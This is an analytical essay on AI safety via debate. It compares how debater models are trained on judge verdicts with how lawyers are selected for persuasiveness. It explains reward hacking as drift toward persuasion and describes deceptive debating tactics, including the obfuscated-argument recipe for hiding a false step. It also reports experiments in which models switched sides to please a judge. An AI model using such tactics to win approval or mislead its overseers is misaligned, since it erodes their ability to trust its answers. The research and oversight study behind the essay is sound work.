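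In the same discussion, a commenter called William_S proposed giving the system less to exploit. For example, it could output only single steps of a mathematical proof, and the rater would judge each step without seeing the earlier ones. A harder theorem would need more steps but not necessarily harder ones, so the rater's task would stay the same as the system became more capable. A single step also leaves little room to build up a misleading impression. William_S thought debate might work on other questions if researchers could split arguments in a similar way, but found it hard to know whether they could.

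Judging each step separately gives the system less to exploit, but a false conclusion still needs only one false step to be accepted. If the judge accepts 1 in 1,000 false steps, and the system can try 1,000 different ones with independent chances, at least one will pass about 63% of the time. The method therefore needs either judges who rarely err on single steps or a limit on how many attempts the system gets.

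A third commenter, Ofer, considered whether a developer could avoid so much optimization by stopping at roughly human-level performance and running many copies of the system. But Ofer suggested that good behaviour at a human level may be a much narrower target than high ratings obtained by breaking the rater, and so harder for training to hit.

### What would count as drift toward persuasion

If this view is right, training will drift toward persuasion, with win rate rising while accuracy stalls or falls. Kenton and colleagues could check for this drift directly because they had an answer key. They treat a declining correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers as the sign of reward hacking.

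Some illustrative results show how to apply the definition:

| Proposer's win rate | Proposer's accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% → 85% | 60% → 58% | Drift |
| 60% → 85% | 60% → 80% | No drift, though approval grew faster than accuracy |
| 60% → 50% | 60% → 70% | Drift by the critic |

In the last row, the critic's win rate rose from 40% to 50%, even though the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 30%. By the end, the judge rejected a right answer in at least 20% of debates.

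A debater can become more persuasive without drifting. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues that optimizing debaters to persuade can teach reasoning that transfers better to new questions than training on correct answers does. If accuracy rises along with the win rate, debate is working as its supporters hope. Inflated scores, as in the example where a score of 3 meant a quality of 1.5, aren't drift either, as long as higher-scoring arguments are still better. A more confident style is drift only if it wins debates for wrong answers.

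The hardest result to interpret is a rising win rate with flat accuracy. The proposer may have learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, which is drift. Or it may have learned to explain right answers more clearly to a judge who used to reject them, which makes the verdicts more accurate. To tell these apart, researchers have to check whether the additional wins went to right or wrong answers.

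## The case that a trained opponent keeps debate tied to the truth

Yudkowsky's sentence-writing system has no opponent to contradict it. In debate, training also rewards a second debater for pointing out the first one's tricks. Suppose a proposer discovers that the judge trusts any solution that cites a theorem by name, and it starts winning more debates by citing theorems that don't apply. A critic that writes "that theorem needs a continuous function, and this one jumps at zero" can now win debates it used to lose, so training makes such critiques more common and the citations stop working. Supporters of debate expect most tricks to fail the same way, because a trick would keep winning only if an equally capable opponent couldn't expose it to the judge.

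### Optimal play

Debate is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is always the other's loss. Because no deal could raise both rewards, the debaters have nothing to gain by ignoring each other's tricks. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were acting honestly, but thought this would make matters worse because the two could then agree on false statements that sounded consistent.

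Irving and colleagues base their argument on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar facing a good opponent would do better by switching to the truth. Both debaters should therefore tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

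"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to the board game Go. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, can show a novice a strong move, but the novice can't tell that it is strong. A second copy of AlphaZero can then show the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score. The quality of the first move depends on a vast number of possible continuations, yet one game between strong players is good evidence about all of them, because each player would have chosen a better move if there had been one.

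### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealized debate. They replaced the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. If one debater makes one statement, H can settle any question in the class NP, where a right answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. If two debaters take turns, the first wins when

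∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

is true. In words, the first debater has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the reply x₁, there is an answer x₂, and so on until H accepts. With a polynomial number of turns, such debates can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

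Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576 (2²⁰). Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. At least one of her two figures must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks that Alice's figures add up in each round and whether the final number is prime. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no false figure to pick.

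The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without error. It shows that a suitable judge exists for each PSPACE problem, but not that a person is such a judge. Irving and colleagues therefore call it an analogy.

It also does not show that training will find perfect play. The paper describes a cycle that could occur instead: both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to refute lies because nobody tells any, and then one starts lying again and wins. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles. The hope was that debaters close to perfect play would also be close to honest, but the paper calls this "far from a solid argument".

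Their experiment with handwritten digits came fairly close to perfect play, since a search procedure with full access to the judge chose every move. The judge recognized 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games. The liar had to name a false digit at the start in these games. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest player won only 74.4%.

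The opponent removed most of the judge's errors, but many of those that remained were systematic. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, while successful lies mostly passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. An honest player could have refuted "8" by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules allowed players to reveal only the digit's own pixels.

### Choosing a side and attacking one flaw

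Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their side, as lawyers can't, because they wanted to avoid training a debater specifically to fool the judge.

Assigning sides at random trains debaters to argue for wrong answers. On a question with one right and one wrong answer, each debater is assigned the wrong one half the time and is then rewarded only if the judge decides incorrectly. Training compares different arguments for the same side, so in these episodes it reinforces whichever one fooled the judge most often. An argument for the right answer can't outscore it, because every argument in the comparison defends the wrong answer. The opponent practices refuting false arguments in the same episodes, but in self-play the same model also learns to make them.

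Irving and colleagues assigned sides in their experiment, but for a different purpose. If an honest player beats every liar, debaters who are free to choose should choose honesty. Assigning sides is therefore useful for testing a judge, even if it is a bad way to train debaters. But a debater that is trained to win and free to choose will pick the answer it can get the judge to accept, which will be the right one only if the judge and the opponent keep wrong answers from winning.

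The debate game also differs from court practice in that a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others stand. A plaintiff in a civil trial can lose one witness to cross-examination and still win. Under the debate rule, debates can stay short because they follow the most disputed point instead of covering everything. A debater who pads a good case with an appealing but doubtful point also risks losing.

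Judges may find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. The rule also needs adjusting for cases that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when it is overstated.

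### When a trick stops paying

Suppose a proposer can either argue soundly for a right answer or use a trick to defend a wrong one. This table gives invented win rates under three conditions and the resulting judge accuracy.

| Condition | Right answers win | Wrong answers win | Judge accuracy if 50% of proposals are right | Judge accuracy if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 70% | 90% | 40% | 64% |
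| Critic can rebut | 65% | 30% | 68% | 66% |
| Critic has its own trick | 20% | 10% | 55% | 27% |

With no opponent, the trick wins 20 percentage points more often than the sound argument, so training teaches the debater to use the trick. Adding a critic lowers the sound argument's win rate a little and the trick's a great deal, so the sound argument then wins 35 points more often than the trick.

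In the last row, the critic has found a style of attack that makes the judge reject almost every answer. The verdicts are inaccurate, and they get worse as the proposer improves, because most of the answers the judge rejects are then right. This record would be unacceptable in a court. But the judge still accepts right answers at twice the rate of wrong ones, so training still pushes the proposer towards right answers, and a user who sees only the proposer's answers is better off than before.

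The critic's trick still does harm. With a gap of 10 points instead of 35, it takes about seven times as many verdicts to show with the same confidence that right answers do better. The gap could also close or reverse if the critic's attack worked better on long, careful solutions than on short, wrong ones, and the proposer would then no longer gain by being right. A proposer who could reply might expose the attack, but in the DeepMind runs the critic spoke last.

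The example also assumes that the proposer can find the right answer. When it can't, training compares only wrong answers and favours the one that is hardest to refute.

### Judges without a rule book

The comparison with Go is weakest at the end of the game, because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas a debate needs a judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe a Go match as a debate in which every move amounts to the claim "my strategy is the better one". The most convincing answer there is always the most accurate. That isn't guaranteed when the question is where to eat or which immigration policy is better for society. They also note that DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo, couldn't have learned from human approval of each move, because some of its moves looked wrong to experts. When a human judges the debate, playing perfectly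 only means being as good as possible at winning that judge's approval.

Irving and colleagues raised this problem themselves. People show belief bias, a tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The theory suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' abilities are the only practical limit. Nobody has shown that people are above that threshold. Irving and colleagues propose using majority votes, selecting better judges, or limiting debate to questions that people judge well.

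Irving and colleagues also hope that debate can reduce hard questions to steps that people can check without understanding the subject. For example, suppose two debaters disagree about one line of a proof that is thousands of pages long. If they agree that an object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, a judge who has never heard of these terms can still conclude that the object is unique. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't.

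A trained opponent can't correct the judge's errors, but it can steer the debate away from points the judge gets wrong. This narrows the objection to the errors that matter in training, which are those that no reply available to the opponent can avoid.

### When the judge runs out of patience

Kovařík and Carey studied a simplified game called a feature debate, which removes most human weaknesses. The world is a list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. In each round, each debater reveals one feature. Debaters can't lie about features, and the judge updates on each one with perfect probabilistic reasoning. The judge's only limitation is that it stops listening after N rounds.

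If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater alone can reveal every relevant feature. With even one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

In a hypothetical debate, the question is whether ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, are all on. They are, but the debate lasts only five rounds. The honest debater reveals five switches that are on, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge puts the chance that all ten are on at 1 in 32, about 3%, and sides with the opponent. Neither debater has said anything false. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

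Other questions produce unstable debates. If the question is whether an odd number of switches is on, the last unrevealed switch can always reverse the answer. A judge who expects most switches to be off will be confident after every round and change sides whenever a round reveals another switch that is on.

A debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem with its honest opponent's case, which the opponent can answer only by revealing an equally unlikely fix. Each exchange uses up a round, and some problems take several rounds to answer.

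The same paper gives some grounds for optimism. When features are independent pieces of evidence, debaters have a single best answer to give, and the judge can often stop early without changing the result. When the answer depends smoothly on the features and each matters at most half as much as the one before, the error shrinks as the debate gets longer. In one version, 100 rounds bring it below a thousandth of the answer's full range. Real debaters can also make general claims such as "this is a dog's ear", which the model leaves out. These claims let them cover many details at once and hold each other to what they have said.

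It also suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If swapping who speaks last changes the rewards a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Experiments with people cast doubt on the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute. *Writeup* reports debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019. Human experts debated tricky physics questions before judges who knew less, with one debater honest and the other defending a wrong answer. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In early debates without a fixed structure, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable.

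Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or moved the discussion away from their weak points. In more rigid formats, they could exploit ambiguous terms. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, a dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg's displacement" increased, using "iceberg" to mean only the ice when defending one step and the ice plus the air when defending another.

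Barnes and colleagues answered this with cross-examination. An honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know how the argument later developed. If the copy says the phrase means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step that needs the air. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Courts have nothing quite like this, because a human witness can remember what the lawyer is trying to prove.

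Cross-examination didn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update*. In these arguments, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the mistake. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found, although a quick test proves that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't reliably tell which without being able to factor the number.

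They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a related statement A that sounds like something an honest debater would say and is about 50% likely to be true even though F is false. The debater then argues for "A" and for "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. Defending each of them in the same way gives four steps, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, only one of which is false, so checking one at random finds it about 0.1% of the time.

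To a judge, an honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of some honest arguments and already had about 30 steps in each. The largest disagreement over a final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. A dishonest opponent can say there must be a mistake somewhere, and an honest opponent says the same about an obfuscated argument whose flaw it can't locate. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

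One commenter suggested debating whether an argument was suspicious in this way. Barnes replied that an expert's suspicion often comes from experience with many similar problems and is hard to justify step by step. A trained critic faces the same difficulty. Even if it has an incentive to expose the trick and detects it, it may have no way to demonstrate it to the judge, and training would then reward obfuscation.

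### Protocols meant to prevent obfuscation

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, the honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computation. But debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people can judge, instead of breaking a claim into smaller and smaller parts as in the original kind of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this drawback with an AI system that submits a large change to some software. Its debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, whereas in the original kind of debate a judge might only have to check which version of a library was installed.

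Prover-estimator debate tries to keep debates short by letting the critic express uncertainty. It runs like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims that she says settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
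5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

At each level, Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability was, but only if she correctly said whether it was too high or too low. Bob loses whatever she gains. His probability at each level is measured against the one he gives one level down, and at the bottom level against the person's judgment.

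Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with four subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Alice then has to find an error in his estimates, whereas under the older rules Bob lost if he couldn't find the mistake in her argument. She will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only 25 points, and if she obfuscates again he will be off by about 6. She earns little because she can't locate the flaw either.

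Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can avoid losing on average to any dishonest Alice, using not much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice's argument must be stable as well as correct, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, suppose two thirds of published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A long chain of steps that must all hold has a much higher ρ, and Alice may lose with it even if every step is true.

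The protocol therefore rejects some good arguments to avoid accepting obfuscated ones. That is reasonable for safety, but it might exclude much of what a very capable system could teach people.

The guarantees may also be hard to use in training. The proof guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can change the payoff by up to 1. The real advantage could be larger, but one this small would be hard to detect among noisy verdicts. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the paper uses a new definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

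### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Most experiments treat lying as defending an answer that is marked wrong, but a debater might believe the wrong answer it defends. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. The researchers asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, five times each, and then reworded the questions. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers. The models were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now superseded, and none was trained on the debate verdicts. They debated each other in rounds of about 200 words, three turns each, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

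All four models were more persuasive when defending their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the evidence is weak. The same advantage appeared in consultancy, where there was no opponent to refute anything. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether arguing for the truth gave a debater an advantage.

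The judge's own opinions may explain much of the result. When different models debated the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. If the judge shared the debaters' views, arguments for those views would win more often without being better. This explanation also fits a separate comparison, in which GPT-5 saw pairs of arguments by the same model and tended to rate the one against the model's views as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

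Carro and colleagues also compared debates in which both models wrote at the same time with debates in which the second model could read the first's latest argument. When the models took turns, the one that went second won significantly more often in nearly every pairing, which is a warning sign by Kovařík and Carey's check.

Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with its views. Models often switched to the side the judge seemed to prefer, but rarely switched without a description. Claude and Gemini switched less often when they expected an opponent, as supporters of debate would hope, but the two OpenAI models switched more often.

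## The case that lawyers are selected for persuasion too, and how strong that selection is

Trial lawyers study the people who will decide the case, though they can't switch sides to suit the judge, as Carro and colleagues' models often did. Insurance Journal's *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026) describes a recent brain-injury trial in Massachusetts. According to the defence lawyer, the plaintiff's team had the potential jurors' social media posts, property records and job histories on its laptops within an hour of seeing the jury list.

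A lawyer who tries case after case is in a repeated contest. One verdict may leave the lawyer unchanged, but over a career, lawyers who persuade juries may attract more clients, better jobs and more imitators, whether or not their side deserved to win. On this view, courts have operated under selection for persuasion for centuries, and debate training is a faster version of a familiar process. How reassuring that is depends on how strong the selection of lawyers has been.

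### How one verdict affects the next case

The most obvious way lawyers are selected for persuasion is by clients, who prefer lawyers with a track record. Nelson and Epstein (2022) describe this at the US Supreme Court in *Human Capital in Court*. In the 1980s, about a quarter of the private lawyers who argued there had done so before. By the 2000s, most had. These veterans earn about 15 times the average American lawyer's hourly wage. Many will take a case for free, partly because another appearance helps them attract corporate clients.

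Employers also reward results. *Slipping Away from Justice* (Shinall, 2010) cites research by the economist Richard Boylan, which found that federal prosecutors who obtained longer prison sentences were more likely to become federal judges or partners in large law firms.

Lawyers can also learn from their own cases, but there is some evidence that they don't learn much about juries this way. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial to state their minimum goal and estimate their chances of achieving it. The lawyers were often overconfident, and those with more years of experience forecast no better, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Forecasting is a different skill from winning, but a lawyer who had learned from past verdicts what moves juries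 should be somewhat better at predicting the next one.

Lawyers can learn what other lawyers have tried from trial manuals and jury consultants. The evidence for consultants is mixed. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) cites several studies that cast doubt on whether consultants judge jurors much better than simple baseline methods do.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter described another channel in a 1974 essay, arguing that "repeat players", such as insurers and finance companies, have an advantage over people who go to court once. A repeat player can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones that will help it later. It also sees far more outcomes than any single lawyer. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that routine, low-value claims dominate American state courts, and that high-volume corporate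 plaintiffs often bring them against people with no lawyer. These plaintiffs have enough cases to learn from, but beating an opponent who has no lawyer doesn't require much persuasion.

### Two techniques that spread

In 2009, the jury consultant David Ball and the trial lawyer Don Keenan published *Reptile*, a manual for plaintiffs' lawyers. It advises them to show that the defendant broke a safety rule that protects everybody, so that jurors see the defendant's conduct as a danger to their own families and community, and the verdict as a way to reduce that danger. The name comes from a theory that an ancient "reptilian" part of the brain takes over when survival is at stake. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned the theory, but plaintiffs' lawyers across the United States have adopted the method. Defence lawyers now run seminars on how to resist it. An insurance executive told Insurance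 Journal that new software helps plaintiffs' lawyers make better use of reptile tactics.

The method spread because lawyers thought it worked on juries, which is weaker evidence of its effectiveness than it sounds. Promoters can list large verdicts that followed its use, but such a list omits the losses and doesn't show which cases the plaintiffs would have won anyway. The method can help good cases as well as bad ones, since a defendant who broke a safety rule and hurt someone often deserves to lose.

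Competitive policy debate in American high schools and colleges is a human example with many more scored rounds. Two teams argue over a proposed policy, and a judge picks the winner. Experienced debaters often speak at more than 300 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in conversation, because judges usually treat an unanswered argument as conceded. If a team makes ten arguments in the time its opponents need to answer seven, the judge will usually treat the other three as conceded.

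Trained opponents didn't stop debaters from speaking fast. The best reply to a fast team was to speak fast too, so both sides did. Many debaters later became judges, and they could follow speeches that outsiders couldn't understand. Around 1980, organizers introduced another format, Lincoln–Douglas debate, partly in reaction to this style, but fast delivery later spread there too. Debaters slow down for parents and other untrained judges because they have learned what wins with each kind of judge, as a debater model would.

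Fast delivery in debate shows that competition can move a style of argument far from ordinary speech in a few decades. The change isn't necessarily a drift toward persuasion, since a team that talks faster can also present more real evidence. Debate also offers better conditions for learning than a courtroom does. A student who debates six rounds at each of ten tournaments gets 60 decisions in a year, and many judges explain their decisions afterwards.

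### What experience is worth in court

If verdicts shape lawyers strongly, experienced lawyers should do much better than beginners. Comparing win rates can't show this, because good lawyers may attract or choose strong cases. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) avoided this problem by studying the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The office assigned lawyers to hearing dates months in advance, before anyone knew which defendants would appear, so the match between lawyer and case was random. The data covered 76 lawyers and 11,866 felony cases that began between 2003 and 2005.

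The office's history shows how slowly the legal system can respond to a bad result. In the 1980s, an inexperienced lawyer from the office represented Roberto Miranda, who was convicted of murder and sentenced to death. The Nevada Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1996, and Miranda sued. The county then commissioned a critical review, which led to new training and random assignment of cases. About two decades passed between the trial and the reforms.

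Abrams and Yoon found that lawyers differed a good deal. Overall, 39% of defendants went to prison or jail. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th. The expected sentence was also 5.8 months shorter, against an average of about seven months. (The article's introduction gives 1.2 months for this comparison, which matches the figure in the results for ten years of experience.)

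Part of the 14-point gap may be luck. The lawyers had about 156 cases each, and 76 equally good lawyers with that many cases would show a gap of about 10 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles by chance. Unless the estimate already allows for this, the real gap is smaller than 14 points. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all the lawyers were equally good, so some of the gap is real.

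Experience explained only a little of the difference. Ten more years in the office lowered the chance of incarceration by 1.7 percentage points and shortened the average sentence by 1.2 months, or 17%. A lawyer there might close more than 100 felony cases a year, so ten years is roughly 1,000 cases. Some of the improvement could come from weaker lawyers leaving the office rather than from learning. The law school a lawyer had attended made no significant difference.

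These results are also weak evidence about persuading juries, because far fewer than 5% of the office's felony cases went to trial. Most of a defender's work was bargaining with prosecutors. Lawyers with ten more years of experience were 3.7 percentage points less likely to have a client plead guilty to the original charge, which suggests that they negotiated better or were more willing to go to trial.

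Shinall studied jury trials directly, using data on 320 felony cases from the Bronx, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Washington, DC. Jurors, judges and opposing lawyers had rated each lawyer's skill from 1 to 7. The analysis controlled for the type of crime, the race and sex of defendants and victims, and the number of witnesses and exhibits on each side. One extra point in the jurors' rating of the prosecutor was associated with a conviction rate 22 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical model. The jurors' rating of the defence lawyer had no significant effect.

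Shinall concludes that the skill of prosecutors matters and that people worry too much about the skill of defence lawyers. The evidence for both claims is weak. Jurors may have rated the prosecutor highly because they found the case against the defendant convincing. Ratings by judges and opposing lawyers, who were less likely to make this mistake, didn't predict the verdict. For defence lawyers, the estimate was a 4-point drop in convictions for each point of skill, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the sample of 320 trials was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

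The clearest benefit of experience appears in the Supreme Court, which has no jury. Nelson and Epstein studied 1,080 of its cases from 1980 to 2017 in which a lawyer argued against the federal government. This held the opponent roughly constant, since the government's lawyers are uniformly good. They counted a lawyer as experienced after one earlier argument in the court. They then compared experienced lawyers with first-timers who were alike in other ways, such as whether they had attended a top law school, had clerked at the court or were arguing the more liberal side.

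Experience raised the chance of winning each justice's vote by 11 percentage points and the chance of winning the case by nearly 14. Opponents of the government won only 35% of cases overall, so this is a large advantage. The result for whole cases is less secure than the one for votes, because it was significant only among the matched cases and not in the full data after the same adjustments.

Lawyers who have argued before the court once probably benefit from knowing how it works, including how to handle half an hour of questions from nine justices. One appearance can hardly have taught them which arguments win. The benefit of knowing the court comes quickly and needn't keep growing. It also doesn't obviously help lawyers persuade at the expense of truth, since answering questions well may help the justices understand the case.

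None of the three studies can settle that point. Researchers can check whether the extra wins in a debate about mathematics went to right answers, but they have no such check for court verdicts. A public defender who keeps more clients out of prison may be protecting innocent people, guilty people or both.

### How many verdicts a lawyer gets

Most lawsuits never reach a trial. *The Visible Trial* (George and Yoon) analysed federal district court cases filed from 1980 to 2019. The share that ended in a trial fell from 4.2% in the 1980s to 0.86% in the 2010s for civil cases, and from 7.8% to 2.6% for criminal cases. Civil jury trials are even rarer in several large states. In 2015, juries decided 0.47% of the civil cases that ended in Texas's main trial courts, 0.21% in California's and 0.18% in Florida's, according to *Going, Going, But Not Quite Gone* (Smith and MacQueen, 2017). The same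 paper reports that the average federal trial judge held 24 civil trials on the merits in 1985 and four in 2015.

Lawyers can also learn from decisions other than verdicts. George and Yoon found that judges resolved more than 60% of federal civil cases through dismissals and rulings before trial. But these decisions seldom show how a jury would respond to a particular way of arguing.

Criminal lawyers get the most practice with juries. In Shinall's data from 2000 and 2001, prosecutors had conducted an average of 39 earlier criminal trials in about nine years of practice, and defence lawyers 72 in 14 years. That is four or five trials a year for each group. These figures probably overstate an ordinary lawyer's experience, since a sample of trials tends to overrepresent lawyers who go to trial often.

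At that rate, luck dominates a lawyer's record. If a lawyer wins each trial with probability p, the standard error of the win rate after n trials is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Over 100 trials, the measured win rate of a lawyer who wins half the time has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A lawyer whose true win rate is 55% is therefore only one standard error above a lawyer whose true rate is 50%. Raising the gap to two standard errors takes 400 trials, or 80 years at five trials a year. A single batch of debate training has more than that, with 512 debates.

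The table assumes two lawyers with the same number of trials, one with a true win rate of 55% and the other with 50%.

| Trials each | Standard error of a win rate | Chance that the better lawyer has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 56% |
| 39 | 8 points | 67% |
| 72 | 6 points | 73% |
| 100 | 5 points | 76% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 92% |
| 512 | 2.2 points | 95% |

The comparison with a batch slightly overstates the strength of selection in training. Separating two tactics that win 55% and 50% of the time by two standard errors takes about 800 verdicts on each, or 1,600 in all. That is a little more than three batches if every debate uses one tactic or the other, and more if either tactic is rare. A run with 50,000 verdicts still allows many such comparisons, while no lawyer will have enough trials to make one.

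However, selection can work even when nobody is sure which lawyer is better. A client who always hires the lawyer with the better record after 100 trials will choose the better lawyer about three times in four. Noisy records slow selection, just as random errors in a reward slow learning, but they don't change its direction.

An invented example gives some idea of the speed. Suppose 1 lawyer in 1,000 uses a technique that raises the win rate from 50% to 55%. After every 100 trials, clients compare lawyers in random pairs and send all their future work to the one with the better record, and the losing lawyer's place goes to someone who argues like the winner. If p is the share of lawyers using the technique, the share after one round of selection is

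p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.76

The first term covers pairs in which both lawyers use the technique, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share passes one half after 16 rounds. At five trials a year, a round takes 20 years, so 16 rounds take 320 years. The process would be faster if clients compared more lawyers at once and slower if they chose by price or location.

Techniques spread through the profession faster by imitation than by the rise and fall of careers. The reptile method took hold quickly because lawyers read the manual, went to the seminars and tried it. Imitation favors whatever lawyers believe works, so even an unsound theory of the brain can spread if it comes with an impressive list of verdicts. In debate training, by contrast, a technique spreads only if verdicts reward it or if it accompanies something they reward.

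### What a lawyer can learn from a verdict

Even if a lawyer received as many verdicts as a debater model, the lawyer would learn less from each one. The trials in Shinall's data lasted nearly five days on average, with about eight witnesses and more than 20 exhibits, and the jury announced a result without giving reasons. A lawyer who won could credit the opening statement, a witness or the judge's instructions, but would have little way of checking whether that was right.

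Nelson and Epstein write that to isolate the effect of a lawyer's experience, a researcher would have an experienced lawyer argue a case, then rerun history with a novice and everything else the same. They add that this isn't possible. Debate training, however, routinely replays a debate from a chosen point. Kenton and colleagues compared alternative responses from the same point in a debate, so any consistent difference in the rewards came from the responses themselves.

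The facts explain much of what happens in court. Lera and colleagues tried to forecast how 102,721 civil cases would end, using only what was on record at each point. The plaintiff lost in 44% of the cases, won in 22% and settled in 34%. The forecasts were right 61% of the time. The most useful information was the outcomes of similar earlier cases. The model was also given the past win rates of the judge and the law firms. Fuller information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for cases that were already fairly predictable, but added little for the others.

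Advocacy may still matter at trial. According to a standard economic theory that Lera and colleagues discuss, the parties tend to settle when they agree on who would probably win, so the cases that reach trial are disproportionately close ones. In a close case, a better argument could change the result. But a lawyer looking back on a mix of strong and weak cases would find it hard to separate the effect of the argument from that of the facts.

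Copying is also less exact among lawyers. A model keeps what it has learned in its weights, but a lawyer who admires a colleague's closing argument has to reproduce it from memory or a transcript, for a different client and in a different voice, and may lose some of what made it work.

Finally, a lawyer usually faces new jurors each time, unlike a model trained against a frozen judge. The Supreme Court is an exception. Just 21 justices cast all 9,671 votes in Nelson and Epstein's data, and lawyers can tailor their arguments to particular justices. This may partly explain why experience helped more there than in Las Vegas, but the two settings differ in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

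### Rehearsing one case many times

These differences depend on a lawyer arguing each case only once. Lawyers have long used focus groups and mock trials to test arguments beforehand. In-person mock trials are expensive, but online recruitment has made the process much cheaper. Insurance Journal reports that some plaintiffs' firms now hire as many as 1,200 mock jurors to test a case, paying each less than $60 for about an hour. The lawyers try a different version of the argument on each group until they find the strongest one.

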